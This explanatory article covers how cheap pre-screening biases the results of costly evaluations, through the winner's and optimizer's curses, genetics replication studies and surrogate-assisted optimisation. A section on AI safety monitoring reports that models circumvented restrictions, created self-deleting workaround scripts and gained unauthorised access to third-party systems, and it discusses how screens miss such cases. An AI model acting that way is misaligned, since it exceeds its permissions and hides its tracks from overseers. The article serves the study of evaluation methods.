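# Does cheap pre-screening bias costly safety evaluations?

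## What is pre-screening, and what is the winner's curse?

Pre-screening splits an evaluation into two steps. A cheap predictor scores every candidate, and only those selected by their scores go on to an expensive test. Engineers who optimise designs by computer have worked this way for more than twenty years, and AI developers do much the same when they use a program to select which of a model's outputs people will read. This saves a great deal of money and time, but all the test results come from candidates whose scores looked promising or alarming. A number selected for being high tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Whether pre-screening causes this effect depends on which measurement was used to select the candidates and which number the evaluator reports.

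The cheap predictor is the *screen*. The *costly evaluation* is the full simulation, expert red-teaming (in which specialists attack a model to find its failures) or human review that follows. A *survivor* is a candidate that the screen sends to the costly evaluation, and a *discard* is one that it drops.

### Why evaluations run in two steps

Engineers designing an aircraft wing can simulate the flow of air over a proposed shape to work out its drag, but a detailed simulation may take hours. If each one takes five hours, testing 10,000 shapes on one machine would take nearly six years. So the engineers simulate a few hundred shapes, train a statistical model on the results, and use it to predict the drag of each new shape in a fraction of a second. A model trained on past slow evaluations to predict the results of new ones is called a *surrogate*. The engineers run the full simulation only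 on the shapes with the best predictions, then add those results to the surrogate's training data. Optimisation researchers call this filtering step *pre-selection* and have developed many algorithms for it.

In AI safety, the scarce resource is reading time. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new language model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) describes a review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, summarised them and scored each summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. A language model that grades another model's outputs is called a *model judge*. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts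 at many points during training. This review was part of an alignment assessment that took over a hundred hours of expert time in total. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or about one second per sampled transcript if the experts had done nothing else.

Anthropic does not state how many of these transcripts the researchers read, or whether the judges' scores determined which ones. It says only that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands of transcripts sampled by a variety of means" across the whole assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses nearly the same wording but gives the number of transcripts as "hundreds".

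The rates in the June card come from another pipeline, which monitors most of Anthropic's internal traffic. This pipeline flagged Mythos 5 for circumventing restrictions to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response by the model), and for creating self-deleting workaround scripts in fewer than 0.001%. Anthropic describes several of the cases in detail, but does not say how many completions it monitored or how many flagged cases a person confirmed.

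Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), has clearer counts. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human turn from that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Anthropic employees then read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly worrying misuse, but a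 few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends.

People therefore read 92 transcripts from a pool of 133 million exchanges. A transcript can hold many exchanges, so these figures don't give a meaningful rate. The 30 random transcripts are a useful check on the red-teaming group, but they had also passed the pre-screening. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading conversations that Sonnet 5 had not flagged.

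Some screens have more than one stage. Anthropic (2026) assesses four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems, and describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those in a second, more expensive stage. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. An earlier search had found only three of the four. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, but missed a set that should have been included. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR.

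A crude screen can still be useful. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog using a decline in the user's sentiment during a conversation to choose which conversations AI judges should examine. These conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave. Many users are unhappy for other reasons, but judges that start with these conversations find about twice as many violations for the same effort.

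### Oil leases and the winner's curse

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil industry. When a government auctions the right to drill on a tract of seabed, nobody knows how much oil is there, so each company bids based on its own estimate of the tract's value. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had won everything it bid on in an earlier sale, had then been short of money for a couple of years, and wanted to avoid a repeat. The engineers used data from auctions of federal leases in the Gulf of Mexico and, according to Walls's *Winner's curse*, found that many of the winning bids had been too high.

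Their explanation doesn't assume that any company is foolish. Suppose ten companies estimate the value of the same tract, and their estimates are correct on average, some high and some low. The company with the highest estimate will usually make the highest bid, so the tract goes to the company that overestimated it most, and the same happens with later tracts. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, quotes the engineers as saying that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". The paper tests this hypothesis with a mathematical model of bidding and finds that it holds much more generally than for oil and gas.

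The economist Richard Thaler (1988) turned the idea into a classroom demonstration in which the teacher auctions a jar of coins to the class. Very probably, the average bid will fall well below the value of the coins, because people are cautious, but the winner will still bid more than the coins are worth.

*A Recipe for Disappointment* (Simpson, 2022) applies the same reasoning outside auctions, to trials of teaching methods, where policy makers look through many studies and adopt whatever reported a large effect. Each trial's estimate is the method's true effect plus an error from the chance allocation of pupils to groups. Simpson simulated a large set of such trials, in which the true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.25. Among trials of methods whose true effect was 0.6, the estimates correctly averaged 0.6. But among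 trials that reported an effect of 0.6, the true effect averaged only 0.48, and in about 1.5% of them the method did harm.

Both statements describe the same simulated trials. The first starts from a method's true effect and describes the estimates its trials produce. If those estimates average out to the true effect, they are unbiased in the usual sense. The second starts from the estimate, as anyone choosing between methods must. More methods have a true effect a little below 0.6 than a little above it, so an estimate of 0.6 more often comes from a weaker method with a lucky trial than from a stronger method with an unlucky one.

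The winner's curse is the tendency of a noisy measurement to overstate the true value of whatever was selected for scoring high on it. The curse applies to the measurement used for the selection, which is an important distinction in pre-screening because a two-step evaluation has two measurements.

### The optimizer's curse

A decision maker who compares several options and picks the one with the best estimate faces the same problem as the oil companies, even without rival bidders. On average, the chosen option will turn out worse than its estimate. Harrison and March wrote about the resulting disappointment in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* draws on. Smith and Winkler named the effect the "optimizer's curse" in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), according to a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The optimizer's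 curse* (2026).

For example, suppose three options are all worth zero, and an independent measurement of each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each measurement is right on average. The highest of the three measurements is −1 only when all three are −1, which happens one time in eight, and is +1 otherwise. So the highest measurement averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, even though every option is worth zero.

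Smith and Winkler's own example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, also has three options worth zero, but its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. This overestimate grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 standard deviations of the errors with ten equal options and about 2 with thirty.

To prove this in general, let μᵢ be the true value of option i, let Vᵢ be its estimate, with mean μᵢ, and let i* be the option with the highest estimate.

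- Since V at i* is at least as large as every other estimate, its mean is at least as large as the mean of any of them: E[V at i*] ≥ the largest μᵢ.
- No option is worth more than the largest μᵢ, so E[μ at i*] ≤ the largest μᵢ.

Together these give E[V at i*] − E[μ at i*] ≥ 0. This difference, the expected disappointment, is zero only when the errors never change which option ranks first.

Three equal options are an extreme case, because noise alone decides the winner. The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, and Smith and Winkler (2007) tabulate how fast in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Their original simulation contained an error, and the corrected disappointments are substantially larger than those first printed, except when the options are equal.

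| Gap between the true values of neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the noise | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A decision maker can choose well and still overestimate the chosen option. In the second row, where the gap is one, the decision maker picks the best option nearly three times in four, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high by about half a standard deviation on average. In the first row, no choice can be wrong because the options are equal, yet the disappointment is at its largest. An engineer who only wants a good wing may not care that its predicted drag was optimistic. A safety evaluator usually does care, because the estimate goes into the report.

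As a remedy Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version the true values come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The adjusted estimate is then

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The noisier the measurement, the further the formula pulls the estimate back towards the mean. In Simpson's simulation, m is 0, τ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, so the multiplier is 0.8 and an estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.48, as he found. The adjustment can also change the order of the options. With the same m and τ, an estimate of 0.6 from a small trial with noise of 0.5 shrinks to 0.30, while an estimate of 0.5 from a larger trial with noise of 0.25 shrinks to 0.40. Simpson found such reversals when he adjusted the results of real trials from the Education Endowment Foundation,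 a British charity that had published 106 trials by March 2021. The method's weakness is that it requires knowing, or estimating from a fair set of past results, how widely the true values vary.

### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs from a language model, 100 of them harmful. The costly evaluation is human review, and for simplicity the reviewers never make a mistake. The screen is a classifier that flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore sends the reviewers 80 of the 100 harmful outputs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

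| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Discards | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All outputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This works well for finding harmful outputs. The reviewers find 80 harmful outputs by reading 575, whereas they would have needed to read about 8,000 chosen at random to find as many. The screen's *precision*, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, is 80 out of 575, or 13.9%. Precision around this level is common when screening for something rare, because even a small error rate on 9,900 harmless outputs produces hundreds of false alarms.

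What the developer should then report is less obvious. There are at least four candidates:

- The screen's own scores of the survivors. If the classifier gives each output a probability of harm and passes on those above a threshold, the average probability among the survivors is an average of numbers picked for being high. This is the winner's curse in its plain form.
- The survivors' scores in the costly evaluation, which here means the verdicts of the reviewers on the 575. A different measurement did the picking, so the argument about oil leases does not carry over without further work.
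- The score of the best survivor. In engineering this is the design that performed best in the full simulation. In red-teaming it is often the attack with the highest *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that count as successful. Reporting it adds a second selection, this time on the costly scores themselves.
- The rate, or the worst case, among all the candidates. In the example the rate is 1%, far from the 13.9% among survivors, and the single most harmful output of the 10,000 may well be one of the 20 that no reviewer saw.

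The same screen, with the same data, can leave one of these numbers accurate and another badly wrong, so it makes little sense to call a screened evaluation biased or unbiased without saying which number is meant.

Published figures do not always make this clear. Anthropic's rate of under 0.01% for Mythos 5 covers all monitored completions, which places it in the last group. But the automated pipeline did the counting, so the rate depends on how many cases it missed and how many it flagged wrongly. A similar count in the example would be 575 out of 10,000, nearly six times the true rate. A screen that missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms could give a count below the true rate. The staff who read 62 flagged transcripts and 30 others were instead doing a costly evaluation of survivors.

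The *inclusion probability* of an output is the known chance that it is sent to the costly evaluation. In the example, it is 1 for every survivor and 0 for every discard. A *random audit* applies the costly evaluation to a random sample of the discards, which raises their inclusion probability above 0. If the reviewers also read 500 of the 9,425 discards, chosen at random, each discard has a 5.3% chance of review, and the sample should include about one of the 20 harmful outputs that the screen dropped.

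## Does a separate costly evaluation remove the curse?

A separate costly evaluation provably removes the curse from the survivors' average score, provided that it is a new measurement whose errors are unrelated to the screen's. The curse affects the screen's score because that score was used to select the survivors, and the costly evaluation replaces it with a new one. The best-documented parallel is in genetics, where effects selected from a large scan look too big in that scan and come out smaller when researchers measure them again in new people.

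### The proof

Each candidate has a true value θ, such as the drag of a wing or the harmfulness of an output. The screen's score is S = θ + a and the costly evaluation's score is Y = θ + b, where a and b are errors. A candidate passes the screen if S is high enough, so passing depends only on θ and a.

The proof needs one assumption, E[b | θ, a] = 0. This means that the costly evaluation is right on average among candidates with the same true value and the same screen error.

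- The costly score's error is Y − θ = b, so its average among survivors is E[b | survival].
- Sort the candidates into groups that share the same θ and a. Either everyone in a group survives or nobody does, so selection cannot favour the members with a high b, and b averages zero in every surviving group.
- The average over all the surviving groups is therefore zero as well: E[Y − θ | survival] = E[ E[b | θ, a] | survival ] = 0.

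These steps fail for the screen's own score, S. Its error is a, so a candidate can have a high S because θ is high or because a is high. If a is pure noise with mean zero, then E[S − θ | survival] = E[a | survival], which is above zero whenever the noise affects who survives.

The proof doesn't depend on the threshold, so the result holds whether half the candidates survive or one in a thousand. Even if the screen is badly calibrated or biased against a whole class of candidates, Y is still right on average for those that pass. If the screen passes a fixed number of candidates, such as the top 50 of 1,000, survival also depends on the other candidates' scores. The proof still works if b averages zero given those scores too.

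*MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025) sets out the same requirement, that the error average zero given which treatment won, for experiments that compare several treatments and then estimate the winner's effect. A weaker requirement, that the error average zero over all possible winners, can hold even if the estimate is too high when one treatment wins and too low when another does. The costly score meets the stronger requirement because its error averages zero for each candidate that survives.

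### An example with normal distributions

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the screen and 0.5 in the costly evaluation. The true values and both sets of errors are independent. The top 5% pass the screen.

The screen's scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.414. The cut-off for the top 5% of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a score of 2.33. The average of that top 5% lies 2.063 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors' screen scores average 2.063 × 1.414 = 2.92.

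Half the variance of S comes from θ and half from a. On average, then, half of a high score is true value and half is luck, or E[θ | S] = S/2. (This is Smith and Winkler's adjustment formula with τ and σ both equal to 1.) The survivors' true values therefore average 1.46. The costly errors average zero, so the costly scores average 1.46 too. Other cut-offs give the same pattern:

| Share surviving | Mean screen score | Mean true value | Mean costly score |
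|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 2.92 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

Stricter selection or a noisier screen makes the screen overstate true values more, but neither biases the costly scores. If the screen's errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the top 5% of candidates have an average screen score of 4.61 but an average true value of only 0.92, and their costly scores also average 0.92. A bad screen still wastes costly evaluations on mediocre candidates.

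The costly scores are right on average, but each one in the example still has an error of about 0.5 in either direction, and the mean over 25 survivors has a standard error of 0.1.

In this example, the survivors' scores fall from 2.92 to 1.46 because of *regression to the mean*, not because the full simulation is harsher than the surrogate. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to an extreme error, which is unlikely to recur in the next measurement. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a paper in an epidemiology journal, the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only a subsample that they chose by its first measurement. Pre-screening always selects such a subsample, so some fall between the two scores is normal.

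### Enrichment

The survivors in the example average 1.46, while the whole pool averages 0. The survivors really are better candidates than the rest, and finding them is the purpose of the screen. The 1.46 is misleading only if someone reads it as the average of all the candidates. Likewise, the 13.9% in the earlier example is the correct rate of harm among the survivors.

Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026), in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, measured enrichment in an archive of Cell Painting data, which records the appearance of cells exposed to different chemical compounds. A machine-learning rule used each compound's chemical structure and one initial profile to choose which compounds to measure twice more. The researchers used a separate replicate only to check whether the extra measurements made a compound's profile more reproducible. The rule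 selected 595 of 11,265 compounds. The extra measurements helped for 64.5% of those, compared with 55.7% of the whole library.

The screen was weak. Its predicted gains correlated at only 0.09 with the measured gains, and the enrichment was correspondingly small. But the replicate was not used to choose the compounds, so the usual winner's curse gives no reason to adjust the 64.5% downward. The comparison with the whole library was possible only because the archive already held the extra measurements for nearly every compound, whereas in an ordinary screened evaluation nobody has measured the rejected ones.

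### When the result holds

The published figure has to come from a fresh measurement that doesn't use S. *Survey Design to Monitor Drug Efficacy* (Coffeng, Levecke and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey that breaks this condition, which the World Health Organization recommends for monitoring deworming drugs. Health workers count the worm eggs in people's stool samples, treat and retest only those whose samples contained eggs, and report the percentage by which the count fell. The first count is therefore both the screen and the "before" figure. Egg counts vary from day to day and from sample to sample, and people whose first sample happened to contain many eggs are more likely to be included. Their "before" figure is too high, so even a useless drug would seem to work a little.

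Coffeng and his co-authors simulated this survey and six alternatives on equal budgets, 5,000 times for each combination of infection level and drug efficacy. Reusing the screening count overstated the drug's efficacy, particularly where infections were light or the drug was weak. The bias disappeared when the simulated health workers took a second sample from the selected people before treatment and left the first out of the analysis. On the same budget, the second sample leaves fewer tests for screening and follow-up. If 10% of people test positive, 1,200 tests are enough to screen 1,091 people and follow up 109 when the first count is reused, but only 1,000 and 100 when a second sample is taken. Estimates based on the second sample also tended to be less precise than those from a survey that retests everyone.

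Running the same deterministic classifier twice on the same output does not give a fresh measurement, because the second score repeats the first one's error. Even a different instrument can fail the condition E[b | θ, a] = 0 if it tends to err in the same direction as the screen. For example, a reviewer who sees the screen's score before judging might err this way.

The average must also include every survivor. An evaluator who drops survivors with disappointing costly scores, or publishes only the best one, is selecting on b, which reintroduces the curse in Y.

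### Evidence from genetics

A genome-wide association study looks for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease. It tests hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are single positions in the DNA where people differ. For each SNP, researchers estimate an odds ratio, which is the odds of disease among carriers of a variant divided by the odds among non-carriers. A ratio of 1 means no association. SNPs that pass a strict test of statistical significance go on to a replication study in new people. The first study corresponds to S and the replication study to Y.

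Zöllner and Pritchard (2007), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, simulated such scans and found that the estimates for significant variants overstated the genetic effect by 20% on average. The overstatement depends on the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. A real effect nearly always passes the test in a powerful study, so selection changes the estimate little, but in a weak study it passes only when chance inflates the estimate. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lohmueller and colleagues, which covered 301 studies of 25 suspected disease locations in the genome. For 24 of the 25, the first study reported a higher odds ratio than the later studies supported.

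A psoriasis scan of 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls shows the same thing. Researchers followed it with a replication of 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. *The projack*, a paper on correcting this kind of bias, lists ten of the scan's most significant SNPs. All ten odds ratios were closer to 1 in the replication, though the largest, 2.78, shrank comparatively little.

Discovery and replication studies can differ in ways unrelated to luck, such as how they recruit patients. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023) avoided this problem in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* by randomly splitting data from UK Biobank, a large British health database, into halves of about 166,000 people each. They selected SNPs in one half, re-estimated their effects in the other, and then swapped the halves. Without a winner's curse, about half of the new estimates should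 be smaller than the old ones.

| Trait | Significant SNPs, each half | Share with a smaller estimate in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 6,908 and 7,951 | 71% and 80% |
| Height | 70,020 and 70,634 | 64% and 68% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 31 and 76 | 6% and 100% |

The diabetes results look contradictory, but they rest on very little information. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so their estimates are correlated. After Forde and her co-authors removed this overlap, only two independent SNPs remained in one half and four in the other. With a looser significance threshold, thousands of diabetes SNPs qualified, and at least 98% of them had a smaller estimate in the other half.

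A second estimate can be smaller than the first and still be wrong. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) comes closest to testing this. Palmer and Pe'er collected 100 papers that had tried to replicate a total of 1,652 independent findings about measurable traits. Given the size of the replication studies, 1,498 findings should have replicated if the discovery estimates were accurate, but only 793 did. Correcting each discovery estimate for the winner's curse lowered the expected number to 888, so the curse accounts for most of the shortfall but not all of it.

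Palmer and Pe'er traced the rest to two problems. Many papers gave only the maximum size of their replication sample, even though data were missing for some SNPs, which made the replications' statistical power look higher than it was. Others looked for variants in people of one continental ancestry and tested them in people of another. A SNP often has no effect itself but is correlated with a nearby variant that does, and that correlation can be weaker in a different population. The replication then measures a different θ, and correcting for selection cannot remove the difference. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected estimates predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they found this group of papers by looking for what explained the misfit, but random subsets of the data with similar statistical power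 did not fit as well.

Papers in higher-impact journals, however, replicated more findings than their statistical power allowed. Palmer and Pe'er attribute this to publication bias. If journals favour studies whose replications succeeded, the published replications are also a selected group.

The genetic evidence is an imperfect guide to pre-screening because a replication study recruits different people, which makes its chance errors almost automatically independent of the first study's. In pre-screening, both stages assess the same thing, such as a surrogate and a full simulation of one wing, or a classifier and a reviewer given the same output, so the independence of their errors needs to be checked.

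### Correcting or combining the scores

An evaluator could correct the screen's scores instead of running the costly evaluation, but research on genome scans suggests that this would not reliably remove the bias. Göring and colleagues first drew attention to the winner's curse in genome scans. As Zöllner and Pritchard recount, they found that in weak studies the estimated effect of a significant location was almost uncorrelated with the true one, and concluded that only a large independent sample would give a useful estimate. Zöllner and Pritchard objected that such a sample could be prohibitively expensive. They instead estimated the effect size that best explains the data given that the result was significant. This removed most of the bias in their simulations, with a slight tendency to underestimate. Forde and her co-authors later found that simpler methods built on the same idea often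 overcorrected, and increased the error in several of the Biobank datasets. Other methods did better, but Bowden and Dudbridge state in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (2009) that no unbiased estimate of the top-ranked effect can exist from the first-stage data alone.

The screen's score contains some information, but averaging it with the evaluation's score brings back part of the bias. In the normal example, the simple average is (2.92 + 1.46)/2 = 2.19, which is 0.73 too high. The usual practice is to weight each measurement by its precision, the inverse of its error variance. That gives Y four times the weight of S, and the result, (2.92 + 4 × 1.46)/5 = 1.75, is still 20% too high. Palmer and Pe'er note that genetic studies often publish such pooled estimates because pooling detects more real effects.

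Bowden and Dudbridge compared the options using two scans, each with about 2,000 patients and 3,000 shared controls. The type 1 diabetes scan had a replication with 4,000 patients and 5,000 controls, while the one for Crohn's disease had 1,182 and 2,024. Averaging the odds ratios they list for each disease gives:

| Disease | First scan | Replication | Pooled | Bowden and Dudbridge's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
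| Type 1 diabetes (10 SNPs) | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Crohn's disease (11 SNPs) | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.25 |

For Crohn's disease, the pooled figure stays closer to the first scan's because the replication was smaller. The diabetes row is more reliable because it includes three SNPs that failed to replicate. The Crohn's row includes only SNPs that replicated, and leaving out failures would raise the replication average too.

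Their estimator uses both stages without bias. It starts from Y, which is unbiased, and replaces it with the average value Y would take among all pairs of scores that have the same precision-weighted mean M and would have survived the selection. A standard theorem, due to Rao and Blackwell, guarantees that this averaging adds no bias and cannot increase the variance. Applied to the normal example, with its cut-off of 2.33, the method gives

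M − 0.22 × φ(w)/Φ(w), where w = (M − 2.33)/0.89,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. A candidate with S = 3 and Y = 1.5 has M = 1.8. The correction is 0.27, so the estimate is 1.53, close to the costly score. With S = 5 and Y = 4.5, M is 4.6 and the correction is less than 0.01, because a candidate that good hardly needed luck to survive. Bowden and Dudbridge select SNPs by rank as well as by significance, so their correction depends on the estimates ranked just above and below each SNP. It also assumes that the estimates for different SNPs are independent. *Accounting for selection and correlation* reanalyses the Crohn's data with a method that drops this assumption.

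A Bayesian can also combine the scores by treating the pool's average as further evidence. In the example that average is 0 and gets the same weight as S, so the estimate is (S + 4Y)/6. Among the survivors, the average estimate is (2.92 + 4 × 1.46)/6 = 1.46, which is correct. Like Smith and Winkler's adjustment, this method requires knowing the pool's true mean and spread.

In Bowden and Dudbridge's simulations, their estimator always had a smaller mean squared error than the replication alone. The improvement was greatest when the first scan was much larger than the replication, with 20,000 patients against 2,000. In pre-screening, by contrast, the first measurement is usually crude and the second much better. In the normal example, even without selection, adding S to Y would reduce the typical error only from 0.50 to 0.45, so an evaluator loses little accuracy by publishing the costly scores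 alone.

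## What has optimisation research found about screening with a surrogate?

Most research on pre-selection uses *evolutionary search*, an optimisation method that imitates natural selection. The search starts with a set of candidate designs and creates new ones, called offspring, by mixing the features of existing designs and adding small random changes. It evaluates the offspring, keeps the best as parents of the next generation, and repeats the cycle. The method needs only a score for each candidate, not a formula for what makes a design good, but it needs many scores. *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (Nishihara, Jin and Nakata, 2026) puts the usual budget for problems with expensive evaluations at a few hundred evaluations. With 35 offspring in each generation, 350 evaluations last for only ten generations.

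Researchers mostly test these algorithms on mathematical functions that stand in for the full simulation. Evaluating the function gives an exact result, which they call the candidate's true value. Lower values are usually better, as with drag, so a surrogate is optimistic when its predictions are too low.

### False optima

The plan that takes the least computation is to train a surrogate once and run the whole search on its predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) reports that such a search is very likely to end at a *false optimum*, a point that is optimal for the surrogate but not for the true function. Designs often have many parameters and engineers can run only a few simulations, so building a surrogate that is accurate everywhere is very difficult.

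For example, suppose an engineer has simulated a design at three settings of one parameter, 0, 1 and 4, and found drags of 10, 6 and 6. The curve x² − 5x + 10 passes through all three points and has its minimum at x = 2.5, where it predicts a drag of 3.75. If the true drag there is 7, choosing that minimum gives a worse design than two of the three already simulated, and the predicted drag is little more than half the true drag.

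This surrogate makes no error on its training data. Jin warns that a good fit to the data does not rule out false optima, and considers them more harmful than lower overall accuracy. A search compares a huge number of designs and moves towards those with the lowest predictions, so it tends to find designs for which the surrogate is too optimistic, as *WingBench* (2026) explains for wing design. This is the optimizer's curse, with the surrogate's prediction as the estimate.

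Jin and Branke (2005) point out in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* that running a trained surrogate again only repeats its error, so the search needs the costly evaluation to reveal it. In the example, one simulation at x = 2.5 would return the true drag of 7, and retraining on that result would remove the false minimum.

Most algorithms therefore mix costly evaluations into the search, a practice Jin calls *evolution control*. They may test some candidates in every generation, or all the candidates in some generations. Some early systems had no such check, including programs that composed music. For those programs, the costly evaluation would have required a human listener, and listeners tire quickly.

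An algorithm that tests only some candidates can pick them at random, which would give a fair picture of the surrogate's accuracy, or pick those with the best predictions. Jin describes a comparison of several ways to choose new training data in which simply testing the best-predicted candidates gave the best search results. Picking the best-predicted candidates, which is the usual choice, therefore suits the search better than it suits measuring the surrogate's accuracy across all candidates.

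### How pre-selection works

Ulmer, Streichert and Zell (2004), in *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance*, describe a standard form of pre-selection. Their algorithm first evaluates a random starting population and trains a surrogate on the results. Each generation then has five steps:

1. Create more offspring from the parents than the budget allows anyone to test.
2. Predict the value of each one with the surrogate.
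3. Run the costly evaluation on those with the best predictions.
4. Retrain the surrogate with the new results.
5. Choose the next parents from the survivors by their true values.

In the main experiments, each generation had five parents and 35 full evaluations. One version of the algorithm always created 70 offspring, so the surrogate discarded half of them. If it created only 35, all of them would get a full evaluation and the surrogate would have no effect.

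The algorithm uses the surrogate's predictions only to choose which offspring get a costly evaluation. If the surrogate greatly overrates an offspring, that offspring takes up one evaluation, which reveals the error. It can become a parent only if its true value is good enough.

Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared pre-selection with three other strategies that let untested offspring become parents based on their predicted performance. They ran each strategy 20 times on three functions of ten variables, with a limit of 1,200 evaluations of the actual function. Pre-selection gave the most stable results. On the Ackley function, which has many local optima, it beat a search without a surrogate in almost all of its 20 runs, while the other strategies' results varied widely. But on the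 Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley, no strategy significantly improved on the search without a surrogate when the surrogate was a neural network with a fixed structure.

### Adjusting the strength of the screen

The screen becomes stricter as the algorithm creates more offspring for the same number of costly evaluations. In Ulmer and colleagues' first tests, on the Rosenbrock function and the sphere function (the sum of the squared variables), the search did better as it created more offspring, up to the maximum of 400. The benefit of extra offspring depends on the surrogate and the problem. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Phenotypic Characterisation in Dynamic Multi-Mode Project Scheduling* (2026) reports that extra offspring did not necessarily improve results proportionally.

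Ulmer and colleagues therefore let the algorithm adjust the number of offspring as it runs, creating more when the surrogate has been selecting well and fewer when it has been selecting badly. They judge the surrogate by its selections rather than its average error, because pre-selection only requires picking the right candidates. For example, a surrogate that predicts every design's drag ten units too low still ranks the designs correctly.

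Their quality score works as follows. After the costly evaluation of the 35 survivors, the algorithm checks which five the surrogate had ranked highest and which five are truly best. Each candidate on both lists earns 35 − i points, where i is its true rank. If the lists share only the best and third-best candidates, the score is 34 + 32 = 66. With μ parents and λ costly evaluations, the maximum and the average for a random choice are

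Q_max = μλ − μ(μ + 1)/2 and Q_random = (μ²/λ) × (2λ − μ − 1)/2.

For five parents and 35 evaluations, these are 160 and 22.9. The algorithm creates more offspring in the next generation if the score was above 22.9 and fewer if it was below.

Ulmer and colleagues intend the number of offspring to change more when the surrogate's score is further from the random score. But their printed formula for increases gives the largest step for a score just above random and none for a perfect score, so it probably contains a misprint. In their experiments, the number of offspring rose while the surrogate was accurate and fell when they added noise to the costly evaluations. *Controlled model assisted evolution strategy with adaptive preselection* describes a later algorithm that also adjusts the number according to how well the surrogate predicts the best candidates.

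Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. To measure how well the surrogate chose 35 offspring out of 70, they would need the true values of all 70, but they have true values only for the 35 it chose. They instead measure how well it would have chosen five of those 35, and assume the result is equivalent.

A screen's scores often track the true values less closely among the candidates it selects than across the whole pool. In the earlier example with normal distributions, where the screen's errors vary as much as the true values, the correlation between scores and true values is 0.71 across the whole pool, 0.52 among the top half and 0.35 among the top 5%. The survivors all have similarly high scores, so the screen's errors account for more of the differences between them. If researchers judge a screen by its survivors alone, the same screen will look worse the more strictly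 it selects.

Conversely, a surrogate might wrongly reject a whole group of excellent designs but rank the remaining ones perfectly. It would still earn the full 160 points, because the calculation leaves out rejected designs. For an optimisation algorithm, this matters only if it slows the search down. But the score cannot be used to estimate how many good candidates the surrogate discards.

### The cost of wrong predictions

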